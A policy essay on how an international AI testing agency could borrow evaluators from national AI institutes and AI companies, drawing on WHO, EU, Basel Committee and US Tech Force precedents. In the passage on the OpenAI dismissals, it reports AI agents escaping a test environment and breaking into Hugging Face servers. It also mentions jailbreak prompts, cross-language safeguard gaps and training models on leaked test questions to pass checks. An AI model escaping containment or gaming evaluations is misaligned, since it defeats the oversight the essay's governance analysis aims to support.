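The 2016 resolution asked WHO's Secretariat to write criteria for the remaining secondments and to exclude "managerial and/or sensitive positions". In the criteria it presented a year later, the Secretariat dropped "sensitive" and excluded managerial positions and those that involve validating or approving WHO's norms and standards. Gopakumar (2017) pointed out in *WHO* that a secondee could still help prepare a standard.

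Brazil, India, Egypt and several other states objected at the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet. Ian Smith, a senior WHO official, replied that the framework had never explained the term "sensitive" (Saez, 2017, *Industry, NGOs On Staff At WHO?*). WHO took it to mean mainly posts that handled sensitive information, for example about companies' products or standards. It would have been sensible to put that definition in the criteria, but the Assembly only noted the document and recorded the objections. WHO's website still describes the criteria as submitted for the Assembly's approval.

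A company employee could also reach WHO through a charity. The criteria set no waiting period for someone who has just left industry, and Gopakumar complained that lenders need not declare who funds a secondment. Management Sciences for Health, an American charity that lent someone to a tuberculosis partnership in 2014, listed Pfizer and Shell among its donors. Such gifts show why WHO has to judge each lender individually, though they do not make the charity a front for either company. These judgments are difficult. WHO refuses all dealings with bodies that further the tobacco industry's interests, but it admitted that it had struggled to define this consistently (WHO, 2019).

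Another gap is that WHO does not count some contracts as secondments. Third World Network's *WHO Secretariat bypasses FENSA restrictions on private sector secondments* (2020) describes "nil-remuneration" contracts, under which WHO engages a consultant whom someone else pays. In 2019 the company Preva Group agreed to have an employee work part-time at WHO's headquarters. The Gates Foundation paid Preva directly, and WHO recorded the work as a gift worth $415,000.

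Third World Network calls this arrangement a secondment through the back door. The description is partly right, since a company employee was working inside WHO at somebody else's expense. But the foundation had bought a service from Preva, so the foundation's influence was a bigger concern than Preva's. WHO's Director-General reported that most outside bodies involved in such contracts were universities or foundations, which implies that a few were not.

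It is hard to tell how well WHO has followed its own rules. It reported three secondees from outside government in July 2018, along with their lenders and tasks. According to Third World Network, a report for WHO's board in early 2020 gave no such details and said only that officials had reviewed every proposed secondment. WHO's staff manual now requires it to publish and justify each of these secondments in its annual report.

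Lack of money may put more pressure on the rules. The NCD Alliance, a network of health charities, said in its *158th Executive Board Individual Statement* (2026) that it was concerned about the growing number of proposals for WHO to work with companies, and urged WHO to apply the framework in full despite its financial problems. The statement covers every kind of cooperation and does not say that companies had offered staff.

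### A company's interest and a state's

Governments also lend people who work on rules that will bind them, but a government usually has several interests in the same rule. A ministry may want chemical plants to stay profitable, but it also has to answer to the people who live near them. A chemical company has less reason to weigh both interests, and its employee has spent a career seeing the problem from the company's side. A regulated company can also estimate how much money a weaker rule would save it, and lending one expert for two years would be a cheap way to get that rule.

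A host that reviews competing companies will find it hard to assign reviews to an expert lent by one of them. An expert who reviews their own employer is judging the people who will decide their next promotion. If assigned to a competitor instead, the expert may see designs or test results that would be useful to their employer, and will still remember them after returning. Competitors that know this may give the host less information.

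An expert lent by a company is likely to attract suspicion even if they behave well. According to ALTER-EU, a senior Daimler executive was working in Germany's transport ministry as a "trainee" while Germany was choosing a firm to run its motorway tolls. Daimler was one of the bidders, and it won the contract. ALTER-EU does not show that the executive helped it win, but a losing bidder would have had good reason to wonder whether that had happened.

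Owning shares in their employer gives staff lent by a company a further personal interest, which a civil servant on loan from a ministry would not have. If an engineer owns €200,000 of their employer's shares and a decision lowers the price by 5 per cent, the engineer loses €10,000. The Commission's rules forbid SNEs to hold interests in firms under its authority if these might impair their independence, but do not set a limit in euros. Selling the shares would only partly remove the problem, because many companies also promise employees shares that they receive several years later and cannot sell before then.

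WHO requires every secondee to declare their interests. In 2015 Third World Network objected that this covered only the individual, not the institution that had sent them. The framework now requires WHO to check the institution as well. A company secondee would need both checks, because even a secondee who owns no shares still has a job at the company to return to.

Large firms are also much better placed to lend staff. The firms that ALTER-EU named as having staff at the Commission included Audi, BASF, Deutsche Telekom and KPMG. A small chemical firm or a consumer group could hardly have kept a specialist in Brussels for years on full pay. When only the biggest firms can lend staff, a body that borrows from industry hears mostly from those firms.

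A company might be easier to control than a state in one respect, because the host could write a penalty for leaks into the loan agreement and claim damages. Doing so against a member government would be almost unthinkable. But the host would first have to discover the leak, which seems difficult, judging by the Iraq inspections.

### When industry has the skill

Companies can fairly argue that some skills exist mainly in industry and that people who lack them will write bad rules. BASF's *Who we are* says that exchanging staff with public bodies helps each side understand how the other works. The company says it may take part if the exchange is transparent and there are no conflicts of interest. Its manager's work on REACH would be hard to reconcile with the condition on conflicts of interest.

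Some governments and health groups have also warned against too much suspicion. At the 2017 Assembly, the United States objected to excluding organizations because of a suspected relationship with industry instead of applying the framework's rules. The Global Health Council, a WHO partner, feared that an "overly cautious or punitive" reading would drive useful partners away.

The need for specialist skills justifies some of the Commission's company experts better than others. BASF staff probably knew things about testing chemicals that few officials knew. Tax ministries employ plenty of people who understand company taxation, so it is harder to see why the Commission needed someone from KPMG. It also had little need for a coal company's employee to write about the future of coal, since it could have asked a university or a national geological survey.

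Even when a company has unique knowledge, the host may be able to get it without borrowing staff. WHO lets companies present evidence at hearings and asks for it to be made public. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy supply, gets market information, advice and data from companies through separate advisory boards for oil, coal, energy efficiency, renewable energy and technology. It is not clear whether energy companies also lend staff to the IEA.

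Hearings and advisory boards work well for knowledge that an expert can explain. A chemist, for example, can tell officials in an afternoon why a proposed toxicity test gives misleading results. But if the host organization needs someone to carry out the test, adjust it when it fails and teach others to do it, it must borrow or hire a practitioner, perhaps one who has already left the industry. A former employee may keep friends and opinions from the industry, but no longer depends on the company for a salary.

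### What lent experts may do

The Commission and WHO limit the work of experts lent to them, whoever their employer is. This section includes German ministries because they still accept staff from companies.

| Host | Lent experts may | Reserved for others |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Draft and advise; attend meetings in a delegation; appear in court alongside an official | Managing; negotiating or making commitments alone; approving work; signing official documents |
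| WHO | Do specialised technical work, including preparing standards | Managing; supervising; validating or approving standards; acting as the contact with their lender |
| German ministries, since 2008 | Work on subjects unrelated to their employer's business | Leading positions; drafting laws; anything that touches their employer's business |

WHO bars its secondees from acting as a contact with the organization that lent them, a useful precaution that other hosts could copy. WHO also makes them staff members for the length of the loan, even if the lender keeps paying them, so they take on the duties of ordinary officials while keeping a job at home.

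But WHO, like the Commission, lets outsiders help with drafting, which gives them influence before any official approves the text. WHO's own framework defines standard-setting to include gathering information and preparing the text, and lists undue influence on that process among the main risks. The 2017 criteria nevertheless exclude secondees only from the last step.

Germany's rules close this gap, but they would make it hard to borrow company experts for the work they know best. A BASF specialist in chemical testing could not do that work for the host, because it is part of BASF's business. The host could relax the rule and let the specialist test other firms' products while its own staff wrote the standards and judged the results. It would then have to persuade those firms to let a BASF employee see their products.

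## Lending staff from national AI institutes

National AI institutes don't sell models, so their staff could test companies' products without judging their own employer or its competitors. They already do the work an international agency would need. But the institutes belong to governments, which usually want their countries' companies to succeed. The institutes may also have few evaluators to spare. No worldwide agency tests AI models with borrowed staff yet, so the closest precedent comes from banking.

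### The Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for banks, such as how much capital they must hold to absorb losses. Its 45 members are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU, according to its *Organisation and governance*. The committee's decisions have no legal force under its *Charter*, and it relies on members to write them into their own rules.

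The Basel Committee's Secretariat works at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is based in Basel and serves central banks. Most of its professional staff are on temporary secondment from the committee's members. The charter does not specify how many are seconded or for how long, but the careers of the Secretaries General, who run the Secretariat, give some idea of how long people stay. Stefan Walter of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York took two years' leave to work there from 1994, and later took about three more years' leave to lead it, according to *Walter to run Basel Committee secretariat*. In March 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) announced that Ben Gully, from Canada's bank supervisor, would lead it for three years from August.

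Some people stay much longer. Neil Esho had been in the Secretariat for almost 16 years when the Basel Committee made him Secretary General (Basel Committee, 2022). A few such people can preserve much of the knowledge that secondees would otherwise take home.

The secondees do not write most of the standards. GAO's *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025) describes how the committee produced its last major set, the final Basel III standards. The committee set the priorities, and a policy group below it created working groups of experts from the member authorities. These experts drafted the proposals as part of their regular jobs at home and met at least once a quarter. The committee published drafts for comment and estimated their effects using data from banks. It then agreed on the text by consensus and sent it to the members' governors and heads of supervision for endorsement.

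The Secretariat circulated information, coordinated the groups and kept the records. It had some power, because the Secretary General chaired the policy group that managed the drafting. But the experts who argued over the text openly represented their own authorities, and any member could hold out against a proposal. A secondee with divided loyalties could do less harm in the Secretariat than in the UN's peacekeeping department, where people on loan sometimes supervised staff and made decisions.

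An AI agency could use the same arrangement to write testing standards. It would have to move faster, because the final Basel III standards took from 2011 to 2019, and a method for testing AI models would be obsolete long before a process of that length ended. Taking part also doesn't commit a government to apply the standards. In March 2025, American regulators had still not finished the rules applying the Basel III standards to their banks, although all four American members had helped write those standards.

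The Basel model is less helpful for testing, because the Secretariat does not inspect banks. If an agency borrowed staff to examine unreleased AI models, their individual judgment and discretion would matter much more.

### The EU AI Office

Of the bodies that already borrow staff, the EU AI Office is the closest to an international AI inspectorate. It opened in 2024 inside the Commission's digital department and enforces the EU's AI Act. According to a recruitment notice from the European Commission (2026), it can demand documents from AI companies, order them to correct problems and fine them. An evaluator from a national institute would suit its safety unit, which, according to another vacancy notice (European Commission, 2025), develops testing protocols and assesses the capabilities and risks of models.

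In 2024 the European Commission advertised for an SNE specializing in digital policy to spend a year in the AI Office's unit for AI regulation and compliance. That job seems better suited to a ministry official than to someone who tests models. In autumn 2025 it advertised a two-year SNE post in another unit of the same directorate, to start in the first quarter of 2026. It advertised the post again that December, with allowances and a start in the second quarter, so the first call had apparently failed to fill it. It is not clear how many SNEs work in the AI Office or what share of its staff they make up.

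The office also hires directly. The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026) offered a contract with the Commission. Direct hiring can be slow for scientific posts. Euronews (2025) reported that in May 2025 the office was still looking for a lead scientific adviser to focus on testing general-purpose models. The vacancy had opened the previous winter, and the rules for those models were due to apply from 2 August. A national institute might have been able to lend someone sooner.

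However, the SNE scheme would leave out many of the right people because it does not usually cover people from Britain, Singapore or Japan, whose institutes have led much of the joint testing described below.

### Joint testing without loans

National institutes already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) became its coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

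The network has run several joint tests. One examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Another, in July 2025, covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity in AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

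This kind of cooperation lets institutes compare methods while their staff stay in their usual jobs. It suits models that anyone can use, but it would be harder with an unreleased model, because a company may not want to give ten governments access to it. The company would find it easier to accept a single team in a secure building, and forming that team is the best reason to borrow staff from the institutes.

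*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guide to good practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, would help a team of staff lent by different national institutes to work together. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide's main subjects include how to choose tests, keep results comparable and carry out "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to show the most it can do. If evaluators from London and Seoul use the same settings and scoring rules, they can check each other's results without needing to be retrained first.

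Staff exchanges have received less attention. In a 2024 agreement, the British and American institutes planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and intended to explore personnel exchanges. Belfield (2024) says in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the institutes agreed to exchanges, but the passage he quotes commits them only to "exploring" the idea. AISI's account of the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul covers shared methods and research papers but does not mention exchanges.

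AISI also supports the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This work consists largely of helping outside experts agree on a text, so it is more like the Basel Secretariat's work than an inspector's.

### What published designs provide

Proposals for new AI bodies contain little about borrowing evaluators. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat and suggested that it "could be staffed in part" by people seconded from other parts of the UN. Such loans would raise little concern about national loyalty, since the staff would already be international civil servants, but they would bring in few people who test advanced models.

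The advisory body did not recommend an international AI agency. It found that the case for an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers "has not been made thus far" and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organization. It listed what such an agency might do if the risks became more serious, including investigating incidents and verifying that states met their obligations, but it did not explain who would do this work or who would pay them.

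*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written while governments were negotiating the panel, proposed a central committee of 15 to 20 experts with "no direct ties to either industry or government". This is almost the reverse of secondment, since it would exclude anyone on a national institute's payroll. The panel's working groups could each include up to three people with ties to industry. The committee's stricter rule makes sense for a body that summarises research, because universities employ plenty of suitable scientists. It would be much harder to apply to a team that tests unreleased models.

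Belfield comes closer to the idea of lending evaluators. He wants an International AI Agency to grow out of the institutes' network in five stages. The institutes would first test new models, then set up ways to share data and research. Governments would next agree on common safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would monitor compliance and later try out inspections of data centres. He suggests that institutes might specialise, with one studying the inner workings of models and another their use in biology. This would make loans more useful, because an institute could lend a skill that others lacked. But his plan has no secondment scheme, and the exchanges he mentions are between institutes.

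None of these designs therefore has national institutes lend evaluators to an international agency. Chesterman and Hall see the network as a starting point for their agency. Borrowing staff from the network's members would be a natural next step, but the terms of those loans still have to be worked out.

### Which institutes could lend

The network's joint work gives a rough idea of which institutes could lend staff. Britain, Singapore and Japan led both of the joint tests described above, and the EU AI Office had the skills to run cybersecurity tests. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has drafted its own guidance on automated tests, which the network's guide builds on. This is imperfect evidence of technical strength, because leading an exercise takes organisers as well as evaluators, and even weaker evidence that an institute could manage without some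 of its best people for two years.

There are also signs that staff are scarce. The EU AI Office was recruiting in July 2026 to strengthen its own team, so it is more likely to borrow staff than lend them. Australia drew on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency, for the language tests. France's institute published advice for the network on what evaluators should do first when time, computing power, access and expertise are limited.

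The table below shows what lending might involve if an agency wanted 30 borrowed evaluators at any one time. The sizes of the agency and the institutes' teams are assumptions.

| Who lends | Evaluators from each lender | Share of a team of 20 | Share of a team of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten network members equally | 3 | 15% | 3% |
| Only Britain, Singapore and Japan, equally | 10 | 50% | 10% |

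A large institute could lend three people without much trouble. An institute with 20 evaluators would find this harder, particularly if the agency asked for its only specialist in biological weapons. At an assumed salary of €100,000 a year, three two-year loans would cost the lender €600,000 in pay. Replacing the staff would cost about the same again, and the institute might not find anyone to hire.

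The agency would also lose working time to turnover. With 30 evaluators on two-year loans, it would need 15 new people every year. If each took three months to learn its systems, that would use an eighth of the borrowed time, equivalent to almost four evaluators. Longer loans would reduce this loss but would be harder on small institutes.

Evaluators would return to their institute knowing how other countries test models, and some would have worked on models that the institute could not examine itself. Lending staff would probably appeal most to institutes with poor access to companies. Institutes with good access would gain less, although the agency would probably want their staff the most.

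### Countries without an institute

If only network members could lend evaluators, very few countries would take part. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs. Other international AI initiatives have similar gaps. In 2024 the UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven non-UN initiatives it examined. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 African countries in its count, but none of the 29 in the Western European and Others group.

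The Basel Committee faces the same problem and gives outsiders several ways to take part. Authorities from non-member countries can join its working groups as observers. A separate institute at the BIS helps supervisors around the world apply banking standards. The committee also has a consultative group that hears about new work early. The group includes authorities from more than 40 countries, 31 of which, such as Ghana, Peru and Vietnam, have no seat on the committee. Outsiders can therefore influence a standard before the committee adopts it, though only members make the final decision.

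An AI agency could go further and pay for evaluators from countries that have no institute. Money alone might not attract many. The UN's and the ICC's trust funds for lent staff from poorer countries achieved little, and people who can test advanced models are scarcer than military officers.

Training people first, as UNMOVIC did with its roster of inspectors, would probably work better. The agency could select programmers and researchers from universities or telecoms regulators, train them alongside experienced evaluators and then call them up for particular tests. It should pay their salaries itself, so that poorer governments could put people forward too.

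These places can also benefit the agency. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, and a rich country's institute may have no one who speaks that language well enough to notice. Someone fluent in Hausa or Quechua would bring a skill the agency lacked.

When a sponsored place ends, an evaluator from a country without an institute has no comparable job to go back to, and an AI company abroad may offer a much better salary. Sponsored places would do more for these countries if their governments promised returning evaluators useful work, such as advising on which AI systems to buy.

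### When a model comes from home or from a rival

Institutes represent their governments' interests. In February, CAISI (2026) promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for high-quality measurement. This is normal for a government body, but an evaluator on loan from CAISI would have to set those interests aside for two years and then go back to promoting them.

If this evaluator tests an American model, they may know it well, which is useful. But a bad result could hurt an American company, and could embarrass the evaluator's own institute if the institute had already found the model safe. The evaluator could protect both without falsifying anything, because a model's score depends on how hard they try to bring out its abilities. An evaluator who gives up early will find fewer dangers, and the score alone will not show that they gave up early. The agency would therefore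 need full records of what each evaluator tried, and a second team to repeat the most important tests.

If the same evaluator tests a Chinese model, they have good reason to be thorough. The greater danger is that they might learn something valuable to American intelligence, such as a way around the model's safeguards or evidence of the developer's progress. A Chinese evaluator testing an American model would raise the same concern in Washington. After what happened in Iraq, neither government is likely to rely on a signed promise.

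The agency could bar evaluators from testing models made in their own country or a rival's. For an American model, that would exclude American and Chinese evaluators and leave those from countries such as Britain, Japan and Singapore. But Britain and Japan are American allies, so China might not consider them neutral. The agency would also lose some of the people who knew the model best. Mixed teams seem more practical, provided no single government supplies most of a team.

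The Basel Committee has used mixed teams to check whether its members' rules match its standards. The teams for its five checks of the United States between 2014 and 2023 included people from 18 member jurisdictions, the Secretariat and two other international organizations, according to GAO's *Bank Capital Reforms* (2026). One team writes each report and another reviews it before the committee approves it, so a biased assessor would have to persuade or deceive many colleagues. The work relies mainly on published laws, though, so it exposes few secrets.

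The committee's studies of bank data involve more confidential material. Each participant must sign an agreement to keep the data secret even after the study ends, not to take it off BIS premises, even electronically, and not to use it for their home organization's purposes. Breaking the agreement carries no formal penalty, but American officials told GAO that the committee could expel an offending member or restrict its access to information. The officials knew of no breaches by their own agencies' staff, but participants' use of what they have learned may go unnoticed.

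An AI agency should copy these rules, but they would protect it less well. The Federal Reserve removes American banks' identities before it passes on their data, but evaluators would probably recognise a well-known company's model from its answers. An evaluator could also easily remember a short prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards, whereas few people could memorise a bank's loan records. The agency could reduce the damage by telling the company about such a weakness immediately, so that the company could try to fix it before the evaluator's secondment ended.

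Security clearance would be a further difficulty, because governments vet their own citizens and rival governments would have little reason to trust each other's vetting. If the agency accepted national clearances, as the Commission does for SNEs, each government could also keep its nationals away from sensitive tests by denying them clearance. The agency could do its own checks, but it would not have access to national police and intelligence files. It would do better to limit what each evaluator can see, whatever clearance they hold.

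Clearance also affects what evaluators can bring with them. Someone who tests whether a model could help build a biological weapon may use questions that their government keeps secret. Canada's institute has recommended that evaluators be open about their methods but withhold sensitive material on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. This is sensible advice for publications, but if governments also applied it to loans, a specialist on loan might arrive without the tests the agency needed, and the agency would have to write its own.

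## Lending engineers from AI companies

AI companies could lend an agency far more people than the national institutes could. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), by the AI law research institute LawAI, reports that the leading companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, while the US government's AI teams are small and overstretched. But those researchers work for the companies whose models an international agency would have to judge.

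### Proposals so far

No known published proposal would have AI companies lend engineers to an international agency. Chesterman and Hall would let "responsible companies" join the coalition that starts their agency, but they want companies to be part of the conversation, "not owners of it". They do not propose that companies lend staff. Belfield would give companies a larger role, in a partnership with the United States and its allies to train the most advanced models, but that project would be separate from his proposed inspection agency.

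LawAI has made the most detailed proposal for borrowing company staff, but it concerns only the US government. LawAI is worried about crises in which officials would need outside experts within days or weeks, such as the theft of a powerful model or an AI system that spreads across computer networks on its own. Even the government's quicker hiring routes usually take three to six months.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and some nonprofits and share the cost with them, but it excludes for-profit companies. LawAI suggests that Congress open the scheme to companies that employ AI security experts, or create a separate exchange for them. An agency could borrow someone only if it could not find the skill another way. Congress could also limit the length of the loans, require agencies to report them, and bar borrowed staff from writing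 rules or making policy.

LawAI's most ambitious idea is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would get security clearance in advance, train together perhaps twice a year and otherwise stay in their usual jobs. In a crisis the government could call them up for up to 130 days a year. It would pay them while they served, and their employers could add to that pay as far as the law allowed. The corps would work much like UNMOVIC's roster of trained inspectors, except that some corps members would return to companies involved in the crisis.

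### The US Tech Force

The US government already brings in technology company staff for other work. In December 2025 it launched the Tech Force, which aims to recruit about 1,000 people, mostly for two years, to modernise federal computer systems and introduce AI. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) runs it. Most recruits are early-career engineers whom the government hires directly. But OPM also wanted more than 100 managers from partner companies, which include Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

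The companies nominate these managers and give them one or two years' unpaid leave. The government pays their salaries, so they are not secondees in the usual sense, but they keep their jobs at the company.

The engineers also keep receiving company shares. Technology companies often pay staff partly in restricted stock units, promises of shares that arrive in instalments if the employee stays. A US criminal law forbids federal employees to take outside pay for their government work. In March 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* that employees could generally keep receiving shares promised before they joined the government.

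The conclusion depends on the company not treating leave for government service more generously than comparable leave. The Justice Department also advised companies to nominate people only after making any discretionary share awards, so that an award does not look like a reward for entering government service. Granting new shares during government service could break the law in some circumstances.

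OPM's director, Scott Kupor, thought the scheme could hardly work without this ruling. He wrote in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (Kupor, 2026) that almost anyone the government wanted from industry would have such shares and that making people give them up would be "unworkable". Kupor is probably right about recruitment, but the ruling leaves others to deal with the harder problem of conflicts of interest. OPM had asked the Justice Department to assume that managers would take no part in any matter affecting their company. The Justice Department also assumed a large, listed company with many lines of business, which describes Microsoft better than a company that mainly builds AI models.

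Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, doubted that recusal would be easy. He told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding shares in an AI company "would have been a no-go" in his time. Kupor promised other limits, such as keeping people from companies out of purchasing decisions, according to Fortune (2026).

Companies were slow to supply managers. In late May 2026 the first was due to start the following week and about 15 more were in the pipeline, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that about 500 engineers had joined the Tech Force by mid-November, half its initial goal. The previous administration's AI hiring drive brought in only about 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. But the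 500 covers the whole programme, so it mainly measures direct hiring.

### Company staff in the US military

The Army's Detachment 201 requires much less of its members than the Tech Force does. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, where they serve part-time as senior advisers. U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) lists them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab. They kept their company jobs, which presumably still provided most of their income.

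Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Army said it would try to prevent conflicts of interest. But according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), the executives would not recuse themselves from the Defense Department's business dealings. An Army spokesman said this was safe because they made no purchasing decisions. That is a weak answer, since a senior adviser can influence what the Army wants long before anyone signs a contract. In June 2026 the Army added three members, for a total of seven, according to The Next Web. The growth suggests that the Army was pleased with the unit, but it doesn't show what the advisers had achieved.

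The Defense Department also has an older and stricter exchange programme, which Congress authorised in its defence bill for 2017 (Department of Defense, 2025). It uses true secondment, in which the company keeps paying its employee. The employee counts as a Defense Department employee under federal ethics law and may not see trade secrets (text of the law on FindLaw). The same rule in an earlier defence exchange also covers any other non-public information of commercial value to the employee's company (text on GovInfo).

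None of these schemes seems designed for testing the lender's own products, so they are better evidence about how to attract company staff than about whether such staff could inspect AI models.

### What company engineers would bring

An engineer who has helped build a recent model knows how training can go wrong and how to run a test across thousands of chips. They can often tell whether a low score means the model is weak or the test was set up badly. Companies publish only part of this knowledge. LawAI points out that AI changes so quickly that the most current expertise usually belongs to people working on the newest systems, so if an agency hired only former company staff, some of them might be out of date after two years.

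But the knowledge of an engineer lent to an agency for two years also goes out of date, unless the agency has unusually good access to new models. Loans of a few months would keep that knowledge current, but an engineer who came and went repeatedly would have more chances to take information back to the company.

Supporters also hope that borrowing engineers from companies would be quick, but the Tech Force took almost six months from its launch to bring in its first manager from a company. Some of the delay was legal, since the Justice Department did not give its first advice on shares until February. Security clearance can take even longer. LawAI found that the higher levels in the United States take at least six months and often a year or more. An agency could probably bring in a company engineer within days only if it had already settled the contract, security checks and conflict-of-interest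 rules.

Companies may also be least willing to lend in a crisis, when their best people would be busy with the same emergency.

### The inspected company as lender

An AI company that lent an engineer to an inspectorate would be paying for one of the people who inspect it. The IAEA does not allow even governments to pay for inspectors through voluntary contributions. The WHO's ban on staff loans from companies and the Commission's near-ban both came from concern about commercial interests, and an agency that could delay a company's most valuable product would have at least as much reason for concern.

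An AI company's engineer working at the agency could see rivals' unreleased models. The engineer might also remember the agency's test questions, and the company could then use them to train its next model to pass the tests without making it any safer.

LawAI accepts that companies might try to influence the agencies that borrow their staff, but argues that the danger is smaller in a crisis, because the loans are short and the work consists mainly of solving specific technical problems. That seems right for a cyberattack. It is less convincing for an agency that tests models, because the result depends largely on technical choices, such as which dangers to look for, how hard to push the model and what score should cause alarm. Even if borrowed engineers are banned from writing rules, governments may require every company to pass next year a test that one of them designs this year.

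### An engineer from company A

Suppose company A lends an engineer for a year to an agency unit that tests unreleased models from A and two competitors, B and C. The unit divides its time equally among the three companies.

The obvious safeguard is to keep the engineer away from A's models. The engineer could then not help with a third of the unit's work, including tests of the models they know best. That share would be smaller if the unit tested more companies, but Belfield expected that international oversight could focus on only five to ten. The engineer would also still have an interest in the other tests, because A might gain customers if the unit found B's model dangerous and B had to delay it. The American standard, which requires recusal from any matter affecting the home company, could therefore exclude the engineer from all three companies' tests. A more practical rule would let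 the engineer test B's and C's models but have someone with no ties to A repeat any test that produced a serious finding. Repeating tests would take some of the time the loan was meant to save. The rule would also not stop the engineer from steering the whole unit towards tests on which A's models do well, which is a subtler bias.

B's and C's secrets are even harder to deal with. Under the Defense Department's rule, the engineer could not see any non-public information that would be commercially useful to A, which covers almost everything about a rival's unreleased model. Because the engineer would also be recused from work on A, there would be no models left to test.

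A looser rule could let the engineer put questions to B's and C's models, but not see the companies' internal documents, training methods or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The engineer could then run ordinary tests, but not those that involve retraining a model or studying its inner workings, where company experience would be especially useful. The engineer would still learn what B's next model could do before the public did, and A could use that information to time its own release. B and C might respond by giving the unit less access.

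The engineer's shares are easier to handle. A could replace any promised shares with a fixed sum paid on the same dates, and the engineer could sell any they already owned. This would not limit what the engineer could do at the agency, although some good candidates would refuse to come if they expected the shares to rise. Kupor thought restructuring such awards would be complex, and it would be harder still at a company whose shares have no market price. The engineer would also lose the remaining payments if A dismissed them.

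When the loan ends, the engineer goes back to A knowing something about B's and C's plans. The agency could require A to keep the engineer off competing products, and out of A's dealings with the agency, for six months. AI moves so fast that much of what the engineer had learned would be out of date by then. But some of the engineer's own skills would be out of date too, and LawAI warns that restrictions after government service can discourage people from serving at all. A rival's training method might also stay useful for longer than six months, and nobody could police what the engineer told colleagues informally. The agency should at least replace any test questions the engineer had seen.

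Finally, A's managers might try to tell the engineer what to do. A written agreement could forbid them to discuss the unit's work with the engineer, and an agency official could handle any necessary contact. The engineer would then be unable to call a former colleague about a technical problem, and would lose part of the network that made them useful. Even then, A may not need to give instructions, because its employees already know which findings would hurt it.

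Under these limits, the engineer could still build the software that runs the tests, find out why a test keeps failing, and teach the agency's staff to do both. They could also try new methods on models that anyone can download. This work is valuable, but it is closer to technical support than to inspection, and the agency's own staff would have to choose the tests and judge the results.

### The OpenAI dismissals

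A company's power to fire people may influence them more than any instruction it gives them. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) includes both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the researchers had done.

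The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR after a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

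The public evidence does not show which side is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and it may have had reasons it could not publish. But if Korbak's account is accurate, it is worrying even if he broke a rule, because OpenAI had invited the evaluator he was talking to. Other employees who deal with outsiders now have a strong reason to be cautious.

None of the three was on loan, but an engineer lent to an agency could face the same difficulty, with two sets of confidentiality rules to follow instead of one. Before the loan began, the company and the agency would need to agree in writing on what the engineer could tell the agency. The company could also promise not to punish the engineer for following the agency's instructions, and to pay a year's salary if it broke that promise. This would protect the engineer from an obvious reprisal, but it would not help much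 if the company passed the engineer over for promotion.

### Other ways to use company skills and money

An agency could get some of the same help without an ordinary secondment.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who employs the engineer | What the agency gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary secondment | Company A | Company A | A tester whom A can recall |
| Unpaid leave with an agency contract | The agency | The agency, while A keeps a job open | A tester on its own payroll who will probably return to A |
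| Pooled fund | All the companies | The agency | Testers of its own choice |
| Answering questions | Company A | Company A | Facts about A's models, but no tester |

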